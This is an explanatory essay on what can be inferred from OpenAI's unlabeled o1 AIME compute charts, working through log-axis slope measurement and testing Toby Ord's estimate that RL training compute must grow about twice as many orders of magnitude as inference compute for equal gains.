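# What can be inferred from OpenAI's unlabeled o1 compute charts

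## What do OpenAI's o1 charts show, and what was left off them?

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), has two scatter plots near the top that show o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam for high school students. In the left plot, accuracy rises with the computation ("compute") OpenAI used to train the model. In the right plot, it rises with the compute the model used to answer the questions. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and neither has numbers.

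People have since relied heavily on these two charts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord read the slopes off them and concluded that compute for the kind of training OpenAI used on o1 has to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as compute for answering to produce the same improvement. Whether he is right depends on what OpenAI plotted, which in turn depends on how a model like o1 uses compute.

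### Two places to spend compute

Developers train a language model in stages. The first, and at the time of o1 by far the most expensive, is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety document released with the model, describes a further stage of reinforcement learning (RL). In the kind of RL relevant here, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes outputs like those that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics suits this method well because a program can check a numerical answer without evaluating the reasoning behind it.

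OpenAI never published the algorithm, so part of that description is inferred. The day after the announcement, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known puzzle benchmark, guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the reward came from automatic checking in areas like mathematics and code, and from human labels for more open-ended tasks.

RL mostly improves the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Akkaya, one of the o1 researchers, compared it to the pencil-and-paper steps between a hard integral and its solution. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. In the same interview, Lightman recalled reading an early version's reasoning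 and finding places where it acknowledged an error and went back to try another approach. Lightman had doubted that a model built to predict one token at a time would ever do that.

The chain of thought also makes the amount of computation per answer vary widely. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it generates, so a chain of thought ten times as long takes about ten times as much. The computation used to produce an answer is called inference compute, or test-time compute. More of it doesn't help with every question. Noam Brown, the third researcher in the interview, gave the capital of Bhutan as an example: someone who doesn't know it could think for two years and be no closer. More thinking does help with a Sudoku, because a solver can try many possibilities and easily recognise the right one. When ARC Prize ran its puzzles on o1-preview, the early version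 that OpenAI released that September, the model averaged 4.2 minutes a puzzle, against 0.3 minutes for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model at the time.

Another way to use more compute on an answer is to run the model many times on the same question and submit the most common result, which is called majority voting or consensus. *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Brown, 2026), reports that this raised the score of Minerva, an earlier mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard test, with the gains flattening out before 100 samples. "More test-time compute" can therefore refer to different methods with quite different returns.

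### The two panels

The charts show o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a fifteen-question exam that American students qualify for through earlier contests. Each answer is a whole number. The left panel (the training panel) is titled "o1 AIME accuracy during training", and the right panel (the test-time panel) is titled "o1 AIME accuracy at test time". The vertical axis on both is "pass@1 accuracy", the share of questions the model gets right in one attempt. Testers usually average this over many attempts to reduce the effect of luck.

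The horizontal axis shows train-time compute in the left chart and test-time compute in the right chart, and both are marked "log scale". On a log scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so a factor of ten (one order of magnitude) takes up the same width from 1 to 10 as from 1,000 to 10,000.

By Ord's reading, the dots in the training panel rise from about 33% to about 66%, and those in the test-time panel from roughly 20% to 80%, both along fairly straight lines. OpenAI published no table of the points, so these values were read off the image, and any error in reading them affects every later calculation.

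Ord reproduces a later version of the chart that adds relative numbers and major ticks, the marks at each power of ten, to the compute axes. The original has only the small ticks in between. Even so, Ord judged that each compute axis covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude, a hundredfold increase.

Because the compute axes have no numbers, readers can't tell where each one starts. The leftmost dot in the training panel could represent $1,000 of computing or $1 million. The panels also have no common unit, so readers can't tell how the results would change if OpenAI moved a given sum between training and test-time compute.

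### What OpenAI wrote about them

OpenAI explains very little about the charts. The caption reads "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". The body text adds that performance improves consistently "with more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)" and with more time spent thinking, and that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pre-training. The parenthesis after "reinforcement learning" is the closest OpenAI comes to defining the compute axis of the left-hand chart.

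OpenAI did not give the size of the model or the unit of compute. It also did not say whether the training dots are snapshots from one run or the end points of several. The difference matters because a developer who planned to stop training at an earlier point might have tuned the run differently. OpenAI also left out how long the answers were at each training dot and how much training the model in the test-time panel had received. The announcement doesn't specify which year's AIME the charts use, although the scores in its text come from the 2024 exams.

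OpenAI also doesn't say how it varied the test-time compute. It could have cut the chain of thought off at different lengths, trained or instructed the model to work for longer, or used another method. The pass@1 label makes majority voting unlikely, because OpenAI reports voting separately from pass@1 elsewhere in the announcement, but OpenAI never confirms that it didn't use voting. Outside developers couldn't run the experiment at the time either because, as ARC Prize complained, OpenAI had fixed one point along the test-time curve for its users and kept the setting hidden.

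OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), published a few months later, fills few of these gaps. It includes a figure on the same two kinds of scaling in competition mathematics. The caption states only that additional RL training and additional test-time compute improve performance, and the surrounding text contains almost nothing about method.

In its announcement, OpenAI gives no reason for leaving the numbers off the axes. It does give reasons for hiding o1's raw chains of thought from users, including competitive advantage, which could well be a reason for omitting the numbers too. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) suggests that laboratories that publish charts of this type without the comparisons a reader would need may not want readers to know how well inference compute is scaling.

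### The scores OpenAI did publish

The announcement gives more detail on o1's results on the 2024 AIME. With one sample per problem, o1 averaged 74%, or 11.1 questions out of 15. A majority vote over 64 samples raised that to 83%, or 12.5 questions. When OpenAI generated 1,000 samples and ranked them with a learned scoring function, o1 scored 93%, or 13.9 questions, which would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States. An appendix gives the first two figures as 74.4% and 83.3%, and reports 44.6% for o1-preview with a single sample. GPT-4o scored 12% according to the main text and 9.3% according to the appendix, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

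These scores don't quite match the charts. OpenAI states that it evaluated o1 at the maximal test-time compute setting unless otherwise specified, so 74% should be about the highest score o1 gets with a single attempt. Yet the test-time panel reaches around 80% on Ord's reading, and the training panel stops at about 66%. Some of the mismatch may be error in reading the dots, but the eight-point gap between the training panel and the headline score is large for that. The charts more likely come from other versions of the model, other settings or another set of exam questions than the headline score does. The panels are probably best treated as evidence about o1's development, and only as weak evidence about the model OpenAI released.

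### Points per order of magnitude

Researchers usually summarise a straight line on one of these charts by its slope, the number of percentage points of accuracy gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a model scores 40% with 1 unit of compute, 50% with 10 units and 60% with 100. Its slope is 10 points per tenfold increase. Going from 40% to 50% takes 9 extra units, and going from 50% to 60% takes another 90.

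A straight line in OpenAI's charts is less encouraging than it looks, because the logarithmic scale is on the horizontal axis, so steady progress requires exponentially more compute. Forethought contrasts this with the familiar chart of Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the logarithmic scale is on the vertical axis and a straight line means exponential progress. The line in OpenAI's charts also can't go on forever, since no model can score above 100%. Over a wide enough range, the dots would trace an S-shaped curve. Forethought's examples from other systems look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, the range where most of OpenAI's dots lie.

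Small differences in slope greatly change how much compute a given gain requires. At 20 points per order of magnitude, gaining 40 points takes 100 times as much compute, but at 10 points per order of magnitude it takes 10,000 times as much, because halving the slope squares the multiplier. Forethought gives an example from classical game-playing programs, where alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent, so the slope on a chart of this kind would double.

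OpenAI's own scores suggest that the gain from extra test-time compute depends heavily on how it is used. Going from 1 sample to 64, an increase of about 1.8 orders of magnitude, raised o1's score by about 9 points with majority voting, or roughly 5 points per order of magnitude. The curve in the test-time panel is several times steeper. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of voting, since a starting score of 74% left little room for improvement, but it shows why the "test-time compute" axis label needs more explanation than OpenAI gave.

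### Why outsiders lean on these charts

OpenAI's o1 charts matter mostly because so little else is public. Ord notes that laboratories often treat the training curves of their leading models as confidential. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI, calls public information on the compute behind reasoning training sparse and points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures it. Epoch AI also knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training, like that for pre-training. OpenAI's two side-by-side panels, which cover the same exam, come close to a direct comparison of training and inference compute, though OpenAI didn't present them as one.

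The OpenAI researchers also considered the charts important, but for a different reason. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the host called the test-time result the most important chart in the release. Brown agreed that it was profound, and admitted to having wondered beforehand whether people would notice, since it was "kind of a subtle point". The researchers' reason was that pre-training was getting very expensive, and test-time compute offered another way to improve answers that developers had barely begun to use. That argument depends only on the right-hand line going up, while Ord's depends on the slopes of both lines, which requires considerably more information from the same data points.

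The slopes matter because developers pay for training once but for inference with every answer. If a company spends an extra ten million dollars on training and the model then answers a billion questions, the improvement has cost a cent per answer, and that figure keeps falling with use. If a longer chain of thought adds a cent to each answer, that cost doesn't fall with use. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the total cost of training the first reasoning models, while the longer answers that produced most of their headline gains could require around 30 times as much inference compute. If that pattern is typical, better models will be much more expensive to run, and fewer people will be able to afford them at full strength. If RL on its own delivers most of the gain, a developer can pay for it once and offer the improvement to everyone at close to the old price.

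## What can be measured on a logarithmic axis that has no numbers?

Ord's conclusion rests on two slopes, and measuring a slope takes less information than the missing numbers might suggest. A straight line on one of OpenAI's charts has the equation

accuracy = a + b·log10(C)

Here C is the amount of compute, b is the slope, and a is the accuracy the line would give at C = 1. The logarithm counts factors of ten, so log10(100) is 2 and log10(1,000) is 3. To find b, a reader needs to know how many factors of ten separate two points, but not the amount of compute at either point.

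### Changing the unit

Suppose a model scores 20% after $10,000 of computing and 60% after $1 million. It gains 40 points over two orders of magnitude, so b is 20, and the line is accuracy = −60 + 20·log10(dollars). Measuring C in cents instead makes each value a hundred times larger and raises its logarithm by 2, so the line becomes accuracy = −100 + 20·log10(cents). In general, multiplying every C by a constant k lowers a by b·log10(k) but leaves b unchanged, so the line shifts sideways and keeps the same slope.

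The slope b therefore does not depend on which unit OpenAI used, which the company did not state. It would be the same for dollars, hours of chip time or FLOP (single arithmetic operations), provided these stayed in fixed proportion to one another.

Leaving out a constant share of the cost also doesn't change the slope. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a recent model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, breaks down the cost of RL for the larger version: 43.8% went on generating attempts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. If Xiaomi had left grading off a compute axis, and grading's share had stayed constant, every point would have moved left by about 6% of an order of magnitude. The slope would have changed only if that share had changed during the run.

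In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), the forum version of the essay, Ord connected RL's poor returns to how little a model learns from it, which is less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as in pre-training. A commenter called Jacob pointed out that needing a constant 10,000 times more compute would shift the line without changing its slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL's disadvantage has to grow as training goes on. Ord largely agreed, and replied that a shift can't explain a different slope.

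### Reading the ticks

A missing scale is much more serious than a missing unit. A reader can measure from the image how many points accuracy rises per pixel, but to get b, the rise per order of magnitude, they also need to know how many pixels wide an order of magnitude is. A rise of 0.1 points per pixel means 10 points per order of magnitude if that width is 100 pixels, and 40 points if it is 400 pixels.

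A reader can calculate the ratio between the slopes in two panels without knowing the decade width, provided it is the same in both, because the width then cancels out. But plotting software can scale each panel separately, so a reader can't safely assume that the widths match when the axes have no marks at all.

OpenAI's axes have tick marks but no numbers. On a standard logarithmic axis, the small ticks are at 2, 3, 4, and so on up to 9 times each power of ten. The gaps between them shrink in a fixed pattern, because going from 1 to 2 doubles the compute while going from 9 to 10 increases it by only a ninth.

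| Gap between ticks | Share of a decade | Width if a decade is 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 30.1% | 60 |
| 2 to 3 | 17.6% | 35 |
| 3 to 4 | 12.5% | 25 |
| 4 to 5 | 9.7% | 19 |
| 5 to 6 | 7.9% | 16 |
| 6 to 7 | 6.7% | 13 |
| 7 to 8 | 5.8% | 12 |
| 8 to 9 | 5.1% | 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 4.6% | 9 |

Suppose a reader enlarges a panel and measures three consecutive gaps of 60, 35 and 25 pixels. The 60-pixel gap must be the one from 1 to 2, since no other gap on a standard axis is 1.7 times as wide as the next. Dividing 60 by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives a decade of about 199 pixels. Measuring the full decade directly, from the start of one 1-to-2 gap to the start of the next, is more accurate because a one-pixel slip causes an error of only 0.5%, compared with 11% for the 9-pixel gap from 9 to 10.

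If a decade, or factor of ten, spans 200 pixels, two dots 400 pixels apart differ by a factor of 100. If accuracy rises by 40 points between them, the slope is 20 points per decade. The reader can also place a single dot relative to a power of ten. A dot 50 pixels to the right of one is a quarter of a decade along, at about 1.8 times its value. The reader still can't tell which power of ten that is or what unit it is in.

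On a logarithmic axis, nine gaps between small ticks make up one factor of ten. Reading each gap as a factor of ten therefore overstates the growth in compute. A commenter on the forum LessWrong did this at first and wondered whether the uneven spacing was there to exaggerate the slope, before realising that logarithmic axes normally look this way. Two factors of ten contain 18 gaps, so the mistake turns a 100-fold increase in compute into a 10^18-fold one. In the example, it lowers the slope from 20 points per order of magnitude to 2.2, so a further 10 points of accuracy seem to need 4.5 more orders of magnitude instead of half of one. The ratio of the two panels' slopes is still correct if both panels have the same ticks, because both slopes are divided by nine.

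### Does each panel span two orders of magnitude?

Ord settled on two orders of magnitude before citing any chart with numbers on it. In the forum version, from October 2025, which has only the original panels, Ord says the test-time panel "almost certainly" shows the climb from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in inference compute. In the version deposited with Oxford's repository in January 2026, Ord adds the labelled chart as confirmation and drops the "almost certainly".

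The source of that chart is unclear. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but the reference list has no such entry. It lists "2025a", which is OpenAI's launch page for the later o3 model, and "2025b", which is the launch page for GPT-5.

The best candidate is a different document, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published under its own name in February 2025. In the text beside the figure on competition mathematics, OpenAI describes the result as one it found while developing and evaluating o1. The publisher, year, model and subject all fit. But OpenAI gives no axis values in the caption or text, and Ord never names the document in his paper, so the match can't be confirmed.

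The gap in the citation probably doesn't matter very much. If OpenAI made the labelled chart from other runs, its numbers would describe another experiment and confirm nothing about the original, but anyone with an image editor could still measure the ticks on the original panels. Relative numbers would also keep most of the information secret, since they give compute as a multiple of an undisclosed amount. A reader could learn from them only what distance on the axis represents a factor of ten. It seems safe to read each panel as spanning two orders of magnitude.

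A slope depends on the distance from the first dot to the last, however, and charts usually have a margin at each end of the axis. If the dots in a panel covered 1.8 orders of magnitude, a slope calculated over 2 orders of magnitude would be 10% too low. An equal margin in both panels would not change the ratio of their slopes.

### What does change a slope

A slope changes when converting the plotted quantity into the one a reader cares about takes more than multiplying by a constant.

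Suppose the axis counts training steps, N, and each step uses more compute than the last because the model's answers keep getting longer. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows roughly as N². Ten times as many steps then means a hundred times as much compute, or two tenfold increases, so a line that gains 20 points for every tenfold increase in steps gains only 10 for every tenfold increase in compute. More generally, if total compute grows as N to the power p, switching the axis from steps to compute divides the slope by p.

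Some developers publish charts with training steps on the axis instead of compute. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, plots accuracy and response length against RL training steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 68% to 80%, while responses grew to an average of more than 20,000 tokens. Longer responses take more compute to generate, so a reader who treated steps as compute would probably overestimate the slope. OpenAI's training panel is labeled with compute, so it needs no such correction if the label is accurate.

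Leaving out an earlier stage of training has the opposite effect. Suppose the axis runs from 1 to 100 units, accuracy rises 40 points along a straight line, and the developer had already used 10 units that the axis omits. Total compute then runs from 11 to 110 units, a factor of 10 instead of 100, so the average slope doubles from 20 to 40 points per order of magnitude.

The line also bends when plotted against total compute. The middle of the plotted axis, at 10 units, corresponds to 20 units in total, which is 0.26 of an order of magnitude above the starting point. The first 20 points of accuracy therefore arrive at a rate of 77 per order of magnitude, and the last 20 at a rate of 27. A straight line stays straight if the unit changes, or if the axis switches from steps to compute that grows as a fixed power of steps. Adding a hidden stage bends it, so the same dots can't form a straight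 line against both RL compute and total compute. But a straight line doesn't show which of the two was plotted, because nobody knows in advance which should produce one.

Pre-training is the most obvious stage that the axis might omit, because including it would hide most of the growth in RL compute. If RL compute rose a hundredfold to reach 1% of pre-training compute, total training compute would rise by only about 1%, which would hardly register on a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI made a related argument about a later OpenAI chart, reasoning that the earliest o1 on it scored too well for a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute. A smaller omission, such as an earlier round of RL on the model from which the plotted run began, would be harder to detect.

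Both slopes are valid in such a case. A developer deciding how much more RL to buy needs the slope against RL compute, while someone comparing whole training budgets needs the slope against total compute. It is a mistake to measure one and quote it as the other.

### Slopes and bargains

Readers can't work out how much accuracy a given sum will buy from the slope alone, even if they measure it perfectly. On a line with slope b, one extra unit of compute adds about 0.43·b/C points, where C is the compute already used, and OpenAI left C off its charts. Suppose one model has a slope of 10 points per order of magnitude and its developer has spent $1,000 on it so far, while another has a slope of 20 and its developer has spent $1 million. The next dollar buys 500 times as much accuracy on the first model, although its line is half as steep.

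A reader can still compare points on the same line. Across two orders of magnitude, the return on an extra unit of compute falls to a hundredth of its starting value, whatever the unit. Turning that into a budget requires a known cost for some point on the line. *MiMo-V2.6* plots its score on a software engineering benchmark against cumulative RL cost, and puts the total at $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Ten times as much RL on the larger model would therefore cost $26 million at the same prices, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that calculation for o1.

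Numbers on the axis also show where a trend begins. Epoch AI plotted models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against their estimated training compute. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little or no better than random guessing. Above it, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Without numbers on the compute axis, the plot would have the same shape, but a reader couldn't tell how much compute is needed before accuracy starts to rise.

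People also read too much into the height of a dot. Forethought gives the example of o3's results on ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize puzzles, which many people took as a huge advance over o1 within three months. The o3 dots are much higher, but they are also much further to the right. At its high setting, o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 at its low setting, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while hiring a person would cost about $3. OpenAI never showed the two models at the same inference cost, so the chart can't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more spending on inference. ARC Prize had seen a milder form of this problem with o1-preview, which roughly matched the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the puzzles but took about ten times as long.

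A nearly straight curve is weak evidence of a clever method. Researchers got the nearly straight curves that Forethought reproduces from other systems by running language models on each problem up to thousands of times and keeping the best answer. Forethought guesses that o1 does better than such brute force, since o1 took OpenAI so long to develop, but the published chart provides little evidence either way.

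A reader also can't extrapolate the line very far past the last dot. *Test-time compute scaling for OpenAI o1 is a huge deal*, a forum post from minutes after the announcement, took the test-time panel to mean that the upper bound on the model's ability was now "unbounded". Two orders of magnitude of data can't support that, because the dots stop before any plateau and so can't show where one would be. The post also argued, fairly, that a few days of trying out o1 wouldn't reveal what it could do with a hundred times as long to think.

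For a panel that has its ticks but no numbers, the position is as follows.

| Quantity | Recoverable? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Yes | Only within the plotted range |
| Factor by which compute grows between two dots | Yes | The ticks must follow the standard pattern |
| Slope | Yes | Applies only to the kind of compute on the axis |
| Slope ratio | Yes | Each axis must count what the reader thinks it counts |
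| Absolute compute | No | The unit and starting point are missing |
| Cost of the next improvement | No | A reader can find the multiple, but not the sum |
| Gain per FLOP or per dollar | No | It depends on absolute compute |
| Whether training or inference is the better buy | No | It takes both absolute costs and the number of answers the model will give |

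## How was the two-to-one ratio obtained, and how firm is the number?

If each panel spans two orders of magnitude, the accuracies of the first and last dots in each panel are enough to calculate the ratio between the slopes. Ord gives these four accuracies as round figures and doesn't describe how he measured them. He also reports no fitted line or margin of error, so readers have to estimate the ratio's uncertainty from those four figures.

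### Ord's reading

In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord starts with the test-time panel, where a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. In support, he cites almost exactly the same rate of improvement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and roughly that rate for several families of OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. He adds that for some models and benchmarks, accuracy levels off below 80% or improves at a different rate, often a slower one.

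In the training panel, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%. Ord calls this slope "almost exactly half" the slope in the inference panel. A line half as steep needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same rise, so if a 60-point gain takes two orders of magnitude of inference compute, it takes four of RL compute, a factor of 10,000. Ord also says that ten times as much RL compute gives about the same boost as three times as much inference compute.

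Both statements follow from one formula. Call the slope ratio r. For each order of magnitude, RL gains only r times as many points as inference, so it needs 1/r times as many orders of magnitude to keep up. Multiplying inference compute by F therefore takes an RL increase of

F^(1/r)

to match. When r is one half, the exponent is 2, and the RL factor is the square of the inference factor.

Ord's wording became firmer between versions. In the October 2025 essay, he calculates that "at that rate", going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In the abstract of the Oxford version, he writes that RL compute "typically needs" to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference. The labelled chart in that version establishes how wide the panels are, but it gives no new information about how far the dots rise, which is the source of most of the uncertainty in the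 ratio.

"Typically" is also a strong word for the RL evidence. Ord could compare the test-time slope with other companies' models and other benchmarks, but for the RL slope he had the o1 panel and a later chart of o3's training, both from OpenAI. He takes the o3 chart as confirmation.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Ord's endpoints give a ratio of 0.55, slightly more than one half. Neither he nor OpenAI published the figures calculated here from those endpoints. The training panel rises 33 points over two orders of magnitude, or 16.5 points per order of magnitude, while the test-time panel rises 60 points, or 30 per order of magnitude. At the training rate, gaining 60 points takes 3.64 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much RL compute. The published figure of 10,000 is more than twice that.

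The training slope would be exactly half the test-time slope if the last dot were at 63% instead of 66%. AIME benchmarks usually have 30 questions, because each year's exam consists of two fifteen-question papers. The three-point difference is therefore slightly less than one question.

Out of 30 questions, the number answered correctly rises from about 10 to 20 in the training panel and from about 6 to 24 in the test-time panel. The ratio of the gains is therefore 10 to 18, which corresponds to an RL factor of about 4,000. If the training gain were 9 questions, the factor would be 10,000, and if it were 11, the factor would be 1,900.

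### Allowing for the ceiling

Percentage points are an awkward unit for this comparison because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. Near either limit, even a large improvement in the model moves the score only a little. The usual remedy is to work with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, 50% means 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

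logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It has no upper or lower limit, and it turns the most common kind of S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, into a straight line.

On this scale, Ord's training panel rises by 1.37 and the test-time panel by 2.77. The ratio is 0.49, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference takes about 11,000 times as much RL.

| Calculation from Ord's endpoints | Training slope, per order of magnitude | Test-time slope, per order of magnitude | Ratio | RL factor to match 100x inference |
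|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16.5 | 30 | 0.55 | 4,300 |
| Logit | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.49 | 11,000 |
| Ord's rounded ratio | not given | not given | 0.50 | 10,000 |

Percentage points and logits give different slope ratios because the panels cover different ranges of accuracy. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%. The training panel covers only the middle of the curve, from 33% to 66%, while the test-time panel also includes flatter stretches on both sides. The ratio of the training slope to the test-time slope is therefore about 11% higher in percentage points than in logits.

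Two other reasonable scales give nearly the same ratio as the logit. In the training panel, accuracy doubles and the error rate falls by about half, from 67% to 34%. In the test-time panel, accuracy quadruples and the error rate falls to a quarter of its starting value, from 80% to 20%. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the ratio is 0.50 counting doublings of accuracy and 0.49 counting halvings of the error rate. In percentage points, the gains are 33 and 60, which gives a higher ratio of 0.55.

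This is a better defence of "almost exactly half" than Ord offers, since he never mentions logits or error rates. He may have compared the two lines as wholes, in which case his slope needn't match his endpoints exactly. Either way, one half is a fair summary of the ratio, but using it in an exponent causes problems.

### Small errors in the ratio

| Slope ratio r | RL factor that matches 100x inference, 100^(1/r) | Inference factor that matches 10x RL, 10^r |
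|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 28,000 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 0.55 | 4,300 | 3.5 |
| 0.60 | 2,200 | 4.0 |
| 0.65 | 1,200 | 4.5 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the RL factor changes more than eightyfold, while the inference factor less than doubles. Both columns contain the same information about the slopes. The middle column is unstable because it gives the increase in RL, the weaker input, needed to match a large increase in inference, and calculating that puts the uncertain number in the denominator of an exponent. Ord's smaller statement, that ten times the RL has about the same effect as three times the inference, holds across the whole table, but his larger statement doesn't.

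Small errors are enough to move the estimate from one row to another. If each of Ord's four accuracies were off by two points, and the errors all shifted the ratio in the same direction, the ratio could be as low as 0.45 or as high as 0.66, and the RL factor could be from 1,100 to 26,000. Unequal margins at the ends of the axes would have a similar effect. If the training dots covered 1.8 orders of magnitude while the test-time dots covered the full two, the ratio would rise from 0.55 to 0.61 and the factor would fall to about 1,900.

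Fitting a line to all the dots, instead of using only the first and last, would also make each slope less sensitive to an error in any one dot. With ten evenly spaced dots, a least-squares fit (the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots) would cut the standard error of each slope by about 30%. The ratio would be more precise, but the RL factor would still be uncertain by a large multiple.

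The 10,000 figure also depends on extrapolating well beyond the training panel, which covers only a hundredfold increase in RL. Ord's straight line has to be extended 0.85 orders of magnitude past the last dot to rise from 66% to 80%, and 0.79 before the first dot to fall to 20%. So 1.64 of the 3.64 orders of magnitude in the calculation from his endpoints are extrapolation.

The hundredfold increase in RL compute brought a gain of 33 points. On the test-time line, the same gain takes 1.1 orders of magnitude, or about 13 times as much inference compute. If the gain is measured in logits, it takes about 10 times as much. These ratios are much smaller than 10,000, but they don't require extrapolating beyond the plotted points in either panel.

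### Luck on a short exam

Each dot is also an estimate, because a model that samples its answers at random doesn't get the same score every time. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the model's long-run average. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error after one pass over the exam is the square root of 0.25/n, or about 13 percentage points for 15 questions and 9 for 30.

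*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured this effect by testing each of nine models with 20 random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices). It reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points for scores on small benchmarks like the 2024 AIME. The lower end is plausible for single passes, but independent attempts at 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper end may instead be the range from the lowest to the highest score across seeds.

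A single score can be misleading. A table in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) shows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, scoring anywhere from 41.7% to 65.0% on the 2024 AIME depending on the seed. The paper's text describes these scores as averages over 16 runs, but every score is a multiple of one sixtieth, which is what two passes over 30 questions would produce. The spread is also consistent with two passes, since the standard deviation over fifteen of the seeds is about 6 points and the formula predicts 6.4. The gap between the model's best and worst scores is more than two thirds of the total rise in OpenAI's training panel.

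Repeating the exam divides the noise by roughly the square root of the number of attempts. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) collected 128 attempts per question from one model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. The model averaged 27.7%, and the groups' scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With 32 attempts per question, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points across three seeds. These deviations are somewhat smaller than the formula predicts, because questions that a model solves nearly every time or almost never add very little noise.

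The effect on the slope ratio depends on how many attempts went into each dot, which OpenAI doesn't report. The approximate ranges below span one standard error either side, assuming independent errors and using only the end dots.

| Standard error of each dot | Roughly what it takes | Slope ratio | RL factor to match 100x inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | One attempt per question | 0.31 to 0.79 | 330 to 3.4 million |
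| 2 points | 8 attempts per question | 0.50 to 0.60 | 2,100 to 11,000 |
| 1 point | 32 attempts per question | 0.52 to 0.58 | 2,900 to 6,600 |

OpenAI probably ran the exam many times for each dot. If it had run the exam only once per dot, we could infer almost nothing about the RL factor from the panels. The 74.4% that OpenAI reports for o1 elsewhere in the announcement can't come from one pass over 30 questions, because the nearest possible scores are 73.3% and 76.7%. The majority votes reported beside it required 64 samples per question, so OpenAI had plenty of attempts to average. It would be odd to collect that many for a table and only one for the charts at the top of the page, although the announcement doesn't rule it out.

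The smoothness of the charts also suggests that the noise in each dot is small. If the training panel had ten evenly spaced dots, accuracy would rise by just under 4 points from one dot to the next. With 9 points of noise in each dot, the gap between neighbours would vary by about 13 points, and roughly four steps in ten would go down. But OpenAI describes the improvement as smooth, and Ord describes the dots as lying on a relatively straight line. Noise of one or two points per dot fits those descriptions much better.

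However many times a model answers each question, its score still depends partly on luck in which questions the exam includes. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports large differences in models' performance between exams from different years, and calls comparisons based on a single pass over the 2025 AIME questionable.

Much of this luck cancels out in a slope, however. If OpenAI used the same exam for every dot, an easier set of questions would raise all the dots together without changing the slope. The mix of questions can still affect the slope, because an exam with many questions just beyond the weakest version of the model would produce a steeper line than one split between very easy and very hard questions. Using the same exam in both panels would cancel only part of that effect, because the test-time line runs from 6 right answers to 24 and the training line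 only from 10 to 20. A few unusually hard questions could flatten the top of the test-time line without affecting the training line.

The training panel has one more source of random variation. A second training run with the same settings might produce a slightly different model, and no amount of testing on the first model would reveal the difference. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, the results of three independent runs of the same method had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. That is reassuring, but it is one small comparison using a different training method from o1's.

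### Are straight lines justified?

*How well does RL scale?* assumes the dots lie on the central part of an S-curve, where a logistic curve and a straight line are nearly the same. A logistic curve that passes through 20% and 80% stays within 1.7 percentage points of the straight line between them. That is about half a question on a 30-question exam, so it would be hard to tell the two shapes apart from the dots in the test-time panel. The training panel covers an even narrower range, where the difference is smaller still.

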